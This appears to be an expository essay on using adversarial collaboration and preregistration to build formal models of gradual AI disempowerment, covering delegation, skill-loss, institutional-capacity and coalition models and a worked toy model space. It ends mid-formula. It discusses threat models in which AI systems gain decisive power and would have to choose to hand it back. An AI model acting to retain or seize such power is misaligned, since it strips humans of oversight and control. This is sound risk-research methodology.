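# Adversarial collaboration and preregistration in building models of AI disempowerment risk

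## What it means to agree on a model space in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views on a question design, run and write up a study of it together. Preregistration means putting a study's plan on public record, with a date, before anyone knows the results. Psychologists use both to limit the influence of researchers' expectations on their findings. One proposal would apply both practices to building formal models of AI disempowerment, which here means a lasting loss of humans' ability to steer the outcomes that matter to them, with or without extinction. Before either side saw any results, proponents (who think disempowerment or another AI catastrophe fairly likely) and sceptics (who think it very unlikely) would agree on which models to run and what each pattern of results would show.

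Anyone who builds a model of AI disempowerment risk has to make many choices that no data settle, and some of those choices largely determine the answer. The proposal responds to this difficulty.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 in an influential account of how humans might lose control. They argue that humans could lose their influence without the sudden seizure of power that earlier accounts of AI catastrophe mostly described. In their account, AI systems come to outperform people across many kinds of work and take over roles in the economy, culture and government. As institutions depend less on human participation, they become harder to keep in line with human interests, and their drift away from those interests becomes effectively irreversible. Because the loss of influence would be global and permanent,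 it could plausibly end in extinction.

Permanence is central to this thesis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans: they have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Delegation alone does not qualify, since people routinely hand over decisions and keep the power to take them back. The "situational disempowerment" that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes in present-day use of AI assistants does not qualify either. In these cases, relying on an assistant can leave a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Researchers can look for situational disempowerment in current conversations, but permanent, structural disempowerment would happen in the future, if it happens at all, so people use models to study it.

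### Models, forks and cells

A formal model is a set of assumptions written in mathematics or computer code, from which conclusions follow by calculation. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) built one for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. The model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing among themselves, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the model, AI can erode human agency by replacing humans in decision-making roles, gaining decision-making power of its own, or controlling which options reach the humans who decide. In the end state, a single minimal coalition is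 decisive for every choice.

In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gave three reasons why nobody could undo that end state: the AIs in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. A sceptic could accept the algebra of coalitions and still dispute all three, because they are claims about people, machines and institutions.

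Other models are simulations. An analyst can solve some mathematical models on paper, but a simulation has to be run, as *Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation* (2008) explains, and the researcher watches how the system changes along the way. An agent-based model simulates many actors who each follow simple rules, and large-scale patterns emerge from what they do. In a small example from *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), simulated people delegate tasks to an AI, and the program sometimes withdraws the AI's help to test whether quick gains in productivity come with a loss of unaided ability. The paper calls the simulation a "stylized computational testbed" and states that it does not estimate how fast real people lose skills.

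Astobiza (2025), in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, drew a larger conclusion from an agent-based model that tracked a society of cooperators, defectors, super-reciprocators and free riders over 157,097 iterations. In a companion essay, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Astobiza takes the results to suggest that the room for distinctively human agency shrinks as artificial agents improve. But the model's agents represent AI-like systems that differ in how they cooperate. Applying the results to human freedom requires further interpretation, which another reader of the same run might not accept.

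Every model leaves most of the world out. Modellers are usually advised to include only what matters for the question, but people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what matters. A modelling choice, or fork, is a point where a modeller must pick one of several defensible options. Examples include whether institutions can reverse delegation and whether public resistance grows as AI spreads. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that two well-known gradual scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that reinforces the risk and omit the opposition and social conflict that might slow or redirect it. Jedlička also cites a model of self-improving AI whose builders concede that it assumes no outside disruption other than limited resources. Under that assumption, no run of the model can produce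 a future in which society intervenes.

Picking one option at every fork yields one complete model, a cell. The model space is the set of all the cells that the allowed options can make. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) gives the idea in notation: from the potentially infinite range of candidate models, the researcher takes a finite set M = {M₁, …, M_K}, in which each member is a unique combination of modelling choices. If there are n forks and fork i has kᵢ options, the number of cells is

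K = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

provided that every combination makes sense. Three forks with two options each make eight cells. Five forks with four options each make 1,024, the figure that *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) uses to illustrate the growth. A short list of disagreements can therefore produce far more models than a reader could inspect one by one.

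### Why past cases cannot settle the matter

Humanity has never permanently lost control of its future, so nobody can measure how often disempowerment models have been right. Forecasters can do this for a weather model by comparing its predictions with the next day's weather thousands of times.

Economists have argued over a milder version of this problem. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, gave that name to models whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to the economy without enough criticism. Pfleiderer would put models through a reality check before taking them seriously as a guide to policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, replied that economists should test such models rigorously against evidence rather than reject them in advance. Models of disempowerment can only partly be tested this way. Researchers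 can measure some of what goes into them; Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. Such measurements might rule out an option at a particular fork, but they cannot show that the whole combination leads to the outcome in the model.

The lack of a track record also affects how much a model's number is worth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

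P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a sceptic's model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about eleven in a million, and most of it comes from the case in which the model is flawed. The same calculation applies to high estimates. If a proponent's model gives 90% and a reader thinks it has an even chance of being sound, the reader's overall probability could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how high they think the risk is if the model is flawed.

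### Motivated model construction

When events do not correct a badly chosen model, the modeller's hopes and expectations can influence it more. Motivated model construction means choosing a structure or parameters, knowingly or not, because they lead to a preferred conclusion. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, describe the equivalent in data analysis, where researchers may unwittingly adjust their statistics until the outcome is more pleasant or closer to what they expected. The same thing could happen in simulation work if modellers accept runs that give the expected answer but spend longer checking surprising ones for bugs.

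Nobody in that example has committed fraud. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) restates that misconduct in research funded by the US Public Health Service means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not honest error or differences of opinion. A motivated modeller can report every equation and parameter accurately and so fall well outside that definition. The guidance also says that a committee investigating many alleged errors might ask whether most of them changed the data to fit the hypothesis. One could ask much the same of modelling choices that all push the result in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence of wrongdoing because a coherent view of the world will also produce such choices.

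Motivated construction is hard to tell from honest disagreement. A modeller who believes that societies push back against unwelcome technologies will put resistance into the model, while one who believes that competition wears resistance down will make it weak or leave it out. Either choice is honest if the modeller would have made it even had it led to the opposite conclusion, but a reader cannot see that in the finished product. Recording the choice before the run helps, because the modeller cannot then have made it in reaction to the result. This is only a partial safeguard, since an experienced modeller can often guess which way an option will push the result.

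### The tools

Preregistration developed in clinical research, where ClinicalTrials.gov became the most prominent registry, according to *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (2026). In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) trace an early version to a parapsychology journal that used it from 1976 to 1992. In mainstream psychology, some of the first preregistered studies appeared on the Open Science Framework, an online registry, in 2012. In 2013, *Cortex* became the field's first journal to accept registered reports, in which researchers submit their plan to the journal before they have results.

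Adversarial collaboration came out of psychology and neighbouring fields. Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pioneering it and describes the steps. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, collect that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. The practice is somewhat older than Kahneman's use of it, since the list of cases in Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, starts with a 1988 project in which Gary Latham and Miriam Erez designed joint experiments to settle their dispute about goal setting.

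In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every cell of a model space and report all the results. A specification curve plots those results in order, which lets readers see which choices affect them. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Steegen and colleagues (2016) for the multiverse and Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) for the curve, and lists a 1983 method by Edward Leamer as related. The paper also applies the technique to an earlier study, which had found that news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. Varying six of the study's decisions, including the search terms and the statistical model, produced 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, but in some the range of uncertainty included zero. Every combination could draw on real news articles and trade figures, whereas a disempowerment model has no such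 record of its outcome.

A decision rule states in advance what each possible pattern of results will be taken to show. In statistical testing, for example, researchers choose a threshold for rejecting a hypothesis before they look at the data. The parapsychology registry that Wiseman and Watt studied requires confirmatory studies to state their criterion for acceptable evidence. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025) reports an adversarial collaboration between two opposed camps, with an impartial referee, in which one camp preregistered 20% as the level at which student support for restrictions would count as a problem. The paper describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary, but preregistering it meant that nobody could change it after seeing the survey results.

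### What divides the positions

Supporters of joint commitment want proponents and sceptics to agree publicly on the model space and its decision rules before the first run. A simpler alternative is for each modeller to register a plan alone, which requires no negotiation with an opponent. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* (2021) provides a template for such plans, written for researchers who apply models of human cognition. Others oppose fixing models in advance because they think modellers learn what a model should contain by building it. Wagenmakers and colleagues report a related complaint, that preregistration hampers creativity and slows science, but they think creative work and verification alternate and make each other more effective.

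The choice between these positions depends partly on how much modellers' prior views shape their models. Joint commitment takes a lot of effort to prevent a small problem if those views have little effect. If the effect is large, registering alone may not be enough, because a modeller can preregister a slanted design. Isch and colleagues argue similarly that a team running experiments without members who hold competing views may define its measures in ways that miss what matters, even if it is open about its methods.

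It also matters whether opponents can agree on a test. Parker expects adversarial collaboration to struggle where facts and values are entangled, as they are in disempowerment. Two people might accept the same forecast of how much humans will delegate to AI and still disagree about whether humans have lost anything worth keeping.

Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering the important combinations because selecting them is a choice that can sway the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that no multiverse is the "correct" one, and that a large number of alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects. When opponents negotiate the list of options, each can strike out those the other cannot defend, but their agreement does not show that the remaining options include the true account of the world.

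No one appears to have published a jointly preregistered model space for AI disempowerment. The nearest precedent is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in the spring of 2023 and described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together sceptics and people concerned about the risk, and produced probability forecasts that were not based on a shared set of models. Most of the evidence on whether joint commitment would work therefore comes from other fields, especially psychology, where opponents could usually collect data on what they disagreed about.

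## How modelling choices decide whether a model ends in disempowerment

Several published models describe how people might lose something by handing tasks or decisions to AI. Some track one person's skill, others a society's knowledge or a government's ability to overrule its machines. In most of them, one or two assumptions determine the outcome, and changing only those often turns a bad outcome into a tolerable one. The modellers did not necessarily choose these assumptions for that purpose. Most give reasons for their choices, and a few point out the decisive assumption themselves.

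### Whether reliance grows with use

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks and passes a share p of them to an AI. The learner's skill θ runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first part of the bracket represents learning, which comes only from tasks the learner still does. The second represents forgetting, and Δ sets its strength.

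If p never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) from any starting point between 0 and 1. With Δ = 2, a learner who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up at about 0.54, and one who always delegates 90% ends up at about 0.05. Heavy delegation is bad for skill in this version too, but a learner who cuts back recovers.

Now suppose that the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better work than they would do alone, and less whenever it does worse:

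dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θₐ is the AI's skill and κ is the speed at which habits change. The model now has two stable endings, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. The starting point determines which one the learner reaches. With θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a learner who starts at skill 0.5 loses all skill if they initially delegate slightly more than a third of the tasks, and reaches full skill if they delegate slightly less. The more skilled the AI is, the more starting points lead to no skill and full delegation.

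Huang and Vishnoi tried seven variations, including one with an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others and one with a learner who overestimates the AI. They observed two endings in all seven. But delegation responds to performance in every variation, so they test the other assumptions and not this decisive one. In one variation, the learner also learns by studying the AI's work. The low ending then moves from zero to βθₐ/(β + Δ), where β is the strength of that learning. If β equals Δ and the AI's skill, θₐ, is 0.9, the learner keeps a skill of 0.45. Readers would disagree about whether this is a collapse or an acceptable loss.

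The paper's result that AI help eventually leads to worse work than no help depends on a separate assumption, that a learner who practises alone eventually performs perfectly but the AI never does. Anyone who expects AI to outdo the best-practised human will reject this assumption. Without it, the claim about worse work fails, but the model still predicts a loss of human skill.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes a similar choice about an AI that can only give advice. Let r be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Oberman treats r as something the adviser's own messages can raise, and calls this the "central modeling choice". If g is the rate at which messages build reliance and f the rate at which it fades, then from one round to the next

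new r = (1 − f) × r + g × (1 − r)

When the adviser keeps building reliance at the same rate, r approaches g/(g + f). A person whose reliance never fades ends up following the advice completely, and one whose reliance fades as fast as it builds ends up following it half the time. If Oberman had kept r constant, reliance would have been the same at the end as at the start.

In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), AI can strengthen or weaken human thinking, so feedback between people and AI does not have to end badly. The model separates fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. In one range of parameters, though, the stable good outcome disappears once reasoning contributes too little to knowledge.

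A model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar applies the idea to a whole community, whose members add to a shared stock of knowledge when they make the effort to learn for themselves. Accurate AI gives them less reason to do so. According to MIT's summary, modestly accurate AI can bring a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there is a tipping point in the stock of knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. If it could, it might replenish the stock that people had stopped maintaining. The paper adds that the result depends heavily on how readily people cut back their own effort, which nobody has measured.

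### Whether lost ability can come back

Disempowerment has to last, so a model of it needs some reason why people cannot recover what they have lost. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, find one in how people learn. Their model tracks a population's capability H and its rate of delegation D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning and the second represents forgetting. Learning is proportional to H + ε, so people with almost no capability learn very little. Park and colleagues write that irreversibility is "not assumed but emerges mathematically" from this term. But the term is itself a modelling choice that comes from the first of their three axioms, that learning requires existing capability.

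Park and colleagues set ε, which represents the ability to relearn from nothing, at 0.01. Solving the equation shows that if the AI vanished and D fell to zero, capability would climb from zero to one half in about 4.6/α units of time, or about 1.4/α with ε at 0.25. The paper's own test of the same range of ε gives recovery times of 77.8 and 28.0 units. Recovery can take very long if people learn slowly, and Park and colleagues speak of centuries, but the loss is permanent only if ε is exactly zero or nobody ever stops delegating. In their model nobody stops, because delegation keeps rising as long as the AI is more capable than its users.

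Whether a loss of control that lasts centuries counts as permanent depends on the definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not count any finite interruption of control as permanent, but a recovery that takes ten generations might still fail its test of whether humans have realistic means of regaining control.

Data do not settle the shape of the learning term either. Park and colleagues fitted four models to average mathematics scores from seven rounds of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. Their own model fitted best, but it beat a smooth logistic decline by only 1.7 points on the Akaike criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Statisticians usually treat a gap that small as weak evidence. The two models describe past scores similarly but make very different predictions. Under the smooth decline, capability falls gradually as AI improves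 and recovers if the AI goes away. In Park and colleagues' model, capability collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance, and it hardly recovers afterwards. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states.

Even the 85% figure depends on how the model is run. It comes from a simulation of 100 separate agents, some of which lose capability early by chance. In the equations for the population average, the state in which people keep their full capability stays stable until AI fully matches human performance.

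Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers the plainest example of an ending that follows from the structure of an equation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The model tracks C, the capacity of human institutions to contest what AI systems recommend:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − eD − u)

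D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate, e is the erosion that delegation causes, and u is a further loss in years when the capacity goes unused. Every term after the 1 in the bracket is a loss, so capacity can never grow. It stays constant only if institutions delegate no decisions and no capacity goes unused.

Sahoo then tests whether the result is robust by varying the two loss rates. Institutions pass the point of no return after 40 to 50 years with slow erosion, 15 to 20 years with the baseline rates of 8% and 9%, and 8 to 12 years with fast erosion. Sahoo concludes that the timeline varies but the endpoint does not. That is true of this equation, but the test could not have shown otherwise, because every choice of loss rates leads to the same endpoint.

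Adding a term for rebuilding changes the endpoint. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions restore 10% of their missing capacity every year. Even with complete delegation and idle capacity, which together remove 17% of remaining capacity a year at the baseline rates, C settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.17), or about 0.37. Sahoo argues against this option because rebuilding would have to compete for money with crisis response and with AI systems that work faster. That may be right, but it is an argument about how institutions spend money, and varying the loss rates does not test it.

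### What the model measures

A modeller also has to choose what to count as influence. In the RAND model by Moon and Boudreaux, the unit is the decisive coalition, but the result can depend heavily on how one counts these coalitions. Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority, so that any of the ten possible trios is a minimal decisive coalition. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one trio still consists entirely of humans, so by that measure humans have lost 90% of their power to decide things by themselves. But every trio still includes at least one human, so by another measure humans have lost no power, since the two AIs cannot carry a vote alone. If AI systems take a third seat, no all-human trio remains, but nine of the ten still include a human.

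The size of the minimal coalitions, one of the measures that Moon and Boudreaux propose, stays at three throughout, so the change shows only in their membership. Membership also matters in Moon and Boudreaux's end state, because a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice could be a group of AI systems or a military junta.

Identifying such an end state does not show that any society is heading for it, and the reasons Boudreaux gave in the RAND interview for thinking it irreversible are not part of the algebra. The recommendations published with the model also allow for a different outcome. They suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications, and that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. A modeller could add either measure as an option at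 a fork in the model.

Astobiza's agent-based simulation contains no humans, so what it measures is further from what it is supposed to show. It measures, among other things, how closely the artificial agents align with one another and how much stress their environment puts on them. Cooperation lasted only when resources exceeded a certain level, and crowded populations broke into competing groups. Alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37. In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Astobiza calls the simulation a "structural analogue" of hiring software that leaves less room for human judgement. Another reader could take the same alignment figures as a sign that artificial agents remain too divided to displace anyone.

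Other researchers have modelled delegation and found it helpful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews several such models from evolutionary game theory and related fields. In one, people can act for themselves or choose a ready-made artificial agent to act for them, and choosing the agent is the most beneficial option in the long run. In another, artificial delegates spread influence more equally and satisfy minorities more often. But these models measure how well a group does or how fairly it represents its members, and a society could do well on both measures and still be unable to take back control of its decisions.

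After choosing a measure, the modeller has to decide how low it must fall before the loss counts. Park and colleagues mark a "collapse threshold" at 0.3 in one of their results and a "resilience threshold" at 0.5 in another. They also simulate a rule that people must do a fixed share of their work without AI, in a world where AI performs at 90% of the human level. Capability ends at 0.159 without the rule, 0.305 when 20% of tasks are reserved for people, 0.418 at 30% and 0.528 at 40%. Whether a 30% rule prevents the loss therefore depends on which threshold the modeller uses, since capability ends above the first but below the second.

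### Whether anyone pushes back

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out feedback that would slow the process, and cites past resistance to new technology as a reason to include it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, American film and television writers went on strike partly over rules for the use of AI. Jedlička expects the spread of AI to create opposing political blocs, one of people who depend on the AI industry for their living and the other of people who have lost work or autonomy to AI.

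The historical evidence is mixed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, which is roughly what a proponent would expect. Jedlička also notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. That assumption is a modelling choice, and a sceptic can still ask them to model a revolt that security forces fail to contain.

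Regulation raises the same problem. Oberman shows that a cap on influence limits part of a person's loss if something outside the relationship enforces it. But the people who would enforce such a cap also use AI, so it might not hold across a society. A modeller who includes a regulator therefore has to decide whether AI can influence the regulator too.

### Eight models from three forks

A small invented example shows how these choices combine. Its numbers are not estimates. Competing firms delegate a share d of their decisions to AI, and human influence H ranges from 0 to 1. The modeller must make three choices.

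The first choice is whether firms always gain from delegating more decisions. If they do, the delegated share d grows at the rate s × d × (1 − d), where s is the size of the advantage from delegating, and approaches 1. This equation resembles the delegation equations of Huang and Vishnoi and of Park and colleagues. If firms delegate their easiest decisions first and gain nothing from delegating more than 70%, d grows at the rate s × d × (1 − d/0.7) and approaches 0.7.

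At the second fork, the modeller decides whether to assume that the law guarantees people some influence. Without this legal floor, H = 1 − d. With it, H = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − d), which never falls below 0.3 even if firms delegate everything. A proponent might reject the floor because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

The last fork is correction. Either nobody intervenes, or a regulator caps d at 0.5.

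Anyone can work out the long-run values of the eight cells by hand.

| Advantage of delegating | Legal floor | Correction | Long-run d | Long-run H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | None | 1.0 | 0 |
| Constant | Yes | None | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Runs out | No | None | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Runs out | Yes | None | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Constant | No | Cap | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Constant | Yes | Cap | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Runs out | No | Cap | 0.5 | 0.50 |
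| Runs out | Yes | Cap | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The number of these eight cells that end in disempowerment depends on how the word is defined, even when nothing about firms, laws or regulators changes. One cell counts if disempowerment means H below 0.2, and three count if it means H below 0.35. Two of those three have H at exactly 0.30, so changing the definition from "below 0.30" to "0.30 or below" also raises the count from one to three.

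Which forks a modeller includes matters as much as the threshold. A modeller who never thinks of regulators will build only the first four rows, and at the 0.35 threshold the share of rows that end in disempowerment rises from three in eight to three in four. Nothing in that model would be false, so readers would have to notice that an option is missing, which is harder than spotting a doubtful one.

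Adding an option can also change the result. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI differently, so the cap might bind only some firms. If it binds half of them, the advantage is constant and there is no floor, the uncapped firms delegate everything and the capped firms stop at 0.5, which makes the average d 0.75 and H 0.25. This is disempowerment by the looser threshold but not by the stricter one. The calculation also assumes that the uncapped firms do not drive the capped ones out of business, which a proponent might well dispute.

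A count of cells is not a probability, because it treats every option as equally likely, which neither side believes. It also gives double weight to the two futures in the last four rows. Those rows contain only two different values of H, because once the cap applies, H no longer depends on how far delegation would otherwise have gone. Near-duplicates could distort a larger space much more.

### Adding the two sides' beliefs

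Suppose instead that a proponent gives a probability of 0.8 to each option that raises the risk: a constant advantage, no floor and no correction. A sceptic gives each 0.2, and both treat the three forks as independent.

H falls below 0.2 only in the cell that combines all three of these options. If each option has probability p, the probability of that cell is p³, which is 0.8³ = 0.512 for the proponent and 0.2³ = 0.008 for the sceptic. A fourfold difference at each fork therefore becomes a 64-fold difference in the probability that H falls below 0.2.

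H falls below 0.35 when there is no correction and at least one of the other two options also raises the risk. The chance that neither does is (1 − p)², so the probability is

p × [1 − (1 − p)²]

This gives 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 for the proponent and 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 for the sceptic. The looser threshold raises the proponent's figure by half and multiplies the sceptic's by nine.

The next table adds two changes that don't alter either person's opinion about any single fork. In the first, the modellers leave out correction and assume that no regulator acts. In the second, they keep all three forks but assume that the legal floor and the regulator's cap either both hold or both fail. This is reasonable, since a state too weak to cap delegation may also be too weak to enforce a floor.

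| Model space | Proponent, H below 0.2 | Sceptic, H below 0.2 | Proponent, H below 0.35 | Sceptic, H below 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent forks | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.768 | 0.072 |
| Correction left out | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.960 | 0.360 |
| Floor and cap linked | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The sceptic's probability of disempowerment ranges from 0.008 to 0.36 in this table, a factor of 45, though the sceptic has not changed their mind about firms, laws or regulators. The proponent's ranges from 0.512 to 0.96. Much of what looks like a finding is therefore determined before anyone runs the model, by the definition of disempowerment, the list of forks and the assumption about how they are connected. A reader might think that the two nearly agreed if the sceptic published 0.36 and the proponent 0.512, but that they disagreed almost completely if they published 0.008 and 0.96.

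Each additional condition that must hold before H falls below the threshold shrinks the sceptic's figures proportionally more than the proponent's, because the sceptic is multiplying smaller numbers. At the stricter threshold, a fourth independent fork of the same kind would reduce the sceptic's figure from 0.008 to 0.0016, and the proponent's only from 0.512 to about 0.41. A sceptic therefore has a reason to split the path to disempowerment into many separate steps, and a proponent has a reason to describe it as one process with a single underlying cause, though either description may be sincere. Both sides can do this arithmetic before they agree on the forks, so each would know roughly what it was conceding. They would also need decision rules to fix how they will read the results.

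The same arithmetic can show which disagreement most deserves research. At the looser threshold, if both people learned for certain that the advantage of delegating is constant, the proponent's probability would become 0.8 and the sceptic's 0.2. If they learned that it runs out, the probabilities would become 0.64 and 0.04. Certainty about the legal floor would change them by the same amounts. Certainty about the regulator would change them much more, to 0.96 and 0.36 if no regulator acts, and to zero for both if the cap holds. In this example correction is the main crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger one. The arithmetic would not show this if the model space left out regulators.

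## The case for committing jointly and in advance

Supporters of joint commitment would bring in an opponent before the list of modeling choices is final, because someone who expects regulators to step in, for example, will notice if a model leaves them out. The argument comes mostly from psychologists, some of whom took up adversarial collaboration because they were tired of arguing with each other in journals.

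### How the method developed

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez's 1988 project grew out of conflicting evidence about goal setting. SIOP, a society of organisational psychologists, recounts the project in *It was science at its best*. Latham argued that taking part in setting a goal makes little difference to how committed people are to it or how well they perform. Erez argued that people perform better when they have discussed a goal, accepted it and committed themselves to it. Each systematically reviewed the other's studies. They then designed four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

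Daniel Kahneman came to the idea separately. He disliked the usual exchange, in which one researcher publishes a critique, the target replies and the critic answers the reply. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* quotes him as writing that "doing angry science is a demeaning experience" and complaining that hardly anyone in these exchanges admits an error or learns from the other side.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is an example of adversarial collaboration, the alternative that Kahneman helped to develop. The dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought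 people made this error because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording was responsible, because "and" can also add two groups together, as it does in "we invited friends and colleagues".

The two men agreed to test a less ambiguous phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. The three described their method as new until Locke told them about the 1988 project. In an *Erratum* (2001), they apologised and conceded that the method was good but not new.

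Kahneman did not expect the method to convert anyone. The motto of his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* is "People don't change their minds." Mellers and colleagues still disagreed at the end of their own collaboration. They proposed judging such projects by whether the work produces surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test.

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since tried to make the practice more common through a project they run at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*, the project helps scientists with competing views design research that tests both. Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of viewpoint in universities, recommends the method especially for topics where researchers dispute measurement and modelling, as they do with disempowerment.

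### What an opponent can catch

Much of the case rests on Isch and colleagues' argument that openness does not stop a like-minded team from defining its measures badly. They add that researchers often use one word for different things and can argue for years without noticing. One scholar they surveyed valued having to justify each choice to an opponent, because it revealed choices that another team might find arbitrary.

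In Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*, Clark described a project on whether political conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals. The team included a more conservative researcher and several who were more liberal, and it concluded that the usual questionnaires had been written in a way that made conservatives look more authoritarian. The researchers examined 50 questionnaires and discarded all but one. Without their more conservative colleague, the liberal researchers could have preregistered any of the other 49, followed their plan exactly and reported every result. The example comes from an advocate of the method, and it shows only that both sides accepted the remaining questionnaire, which may have faults neither noticed.

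The same thing could easily happen with a measure of human influence. In the five-person committee with two AI members, a proponent could choose the count that shows a 90% loss, and a sceptic could choose the one that shows no loss. Each choice would look reasonable until someone asked about the other count.

Working with opponents also requires researchers to state auxiliary assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated, the extra claims that connect a theory to a particular test. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024), a guide for scientists and conference organisers, warns that researchers find it easy and pleasant to fit each new finding into their favourite theory. Sahoo's assumption that institutions never rebuild lost capacity plays a similar role to an auxiliary assumption, and an opponent on the team could have insisted on a second version in which they do rebuild it.

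An opponent who joins after the results are known is less useful, because by then both sides know which reading suits them. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) describes a "one-way evidential ratchet" in research on consciousness. Supporters may count a successful prediction as evidence for their whole theory, but blame a failed one on an instrument or a statistical method and leave the theory unchanged. Proponents of the disempowerment argument could likewise treat a bad ending as evidence that human influence is fragile and a good ending as evidence that the delegation equation needs work, and sceptics could do the reverse.

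Chis-Ciure proposes that a success should support a claim only if a matching failure, specified in advance, would have counted against that claim or a deeper one. People can still revise their theories under this rule, but they need a new test for whatever has changed. The rule is quite demanding for disempowerment models. If proponents would keep their general thesis unchanged after a model ended well, they could cite a bad ending only as support for the particular equations that a good ending would have counted against, and not for the thesis.

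### Bayesian adversarial collaboration

Opponents who agree on a test still need a way to measure how much a result favours one side. *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) argues that neuroscientists have made little use of adversarial collaboration because they focus too much on refuting theories outright. It proposes that each side write its theory as a statistical model and let evidence accumulate over many studies, none of which has to be decisive.

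Call one side's model M, its unknown quantities θ and the data y. Before anyone collects data, that side states a prior, p(θ | M), which says how plausible it considers each value of θ. The support that the data give the model is the model evidence:

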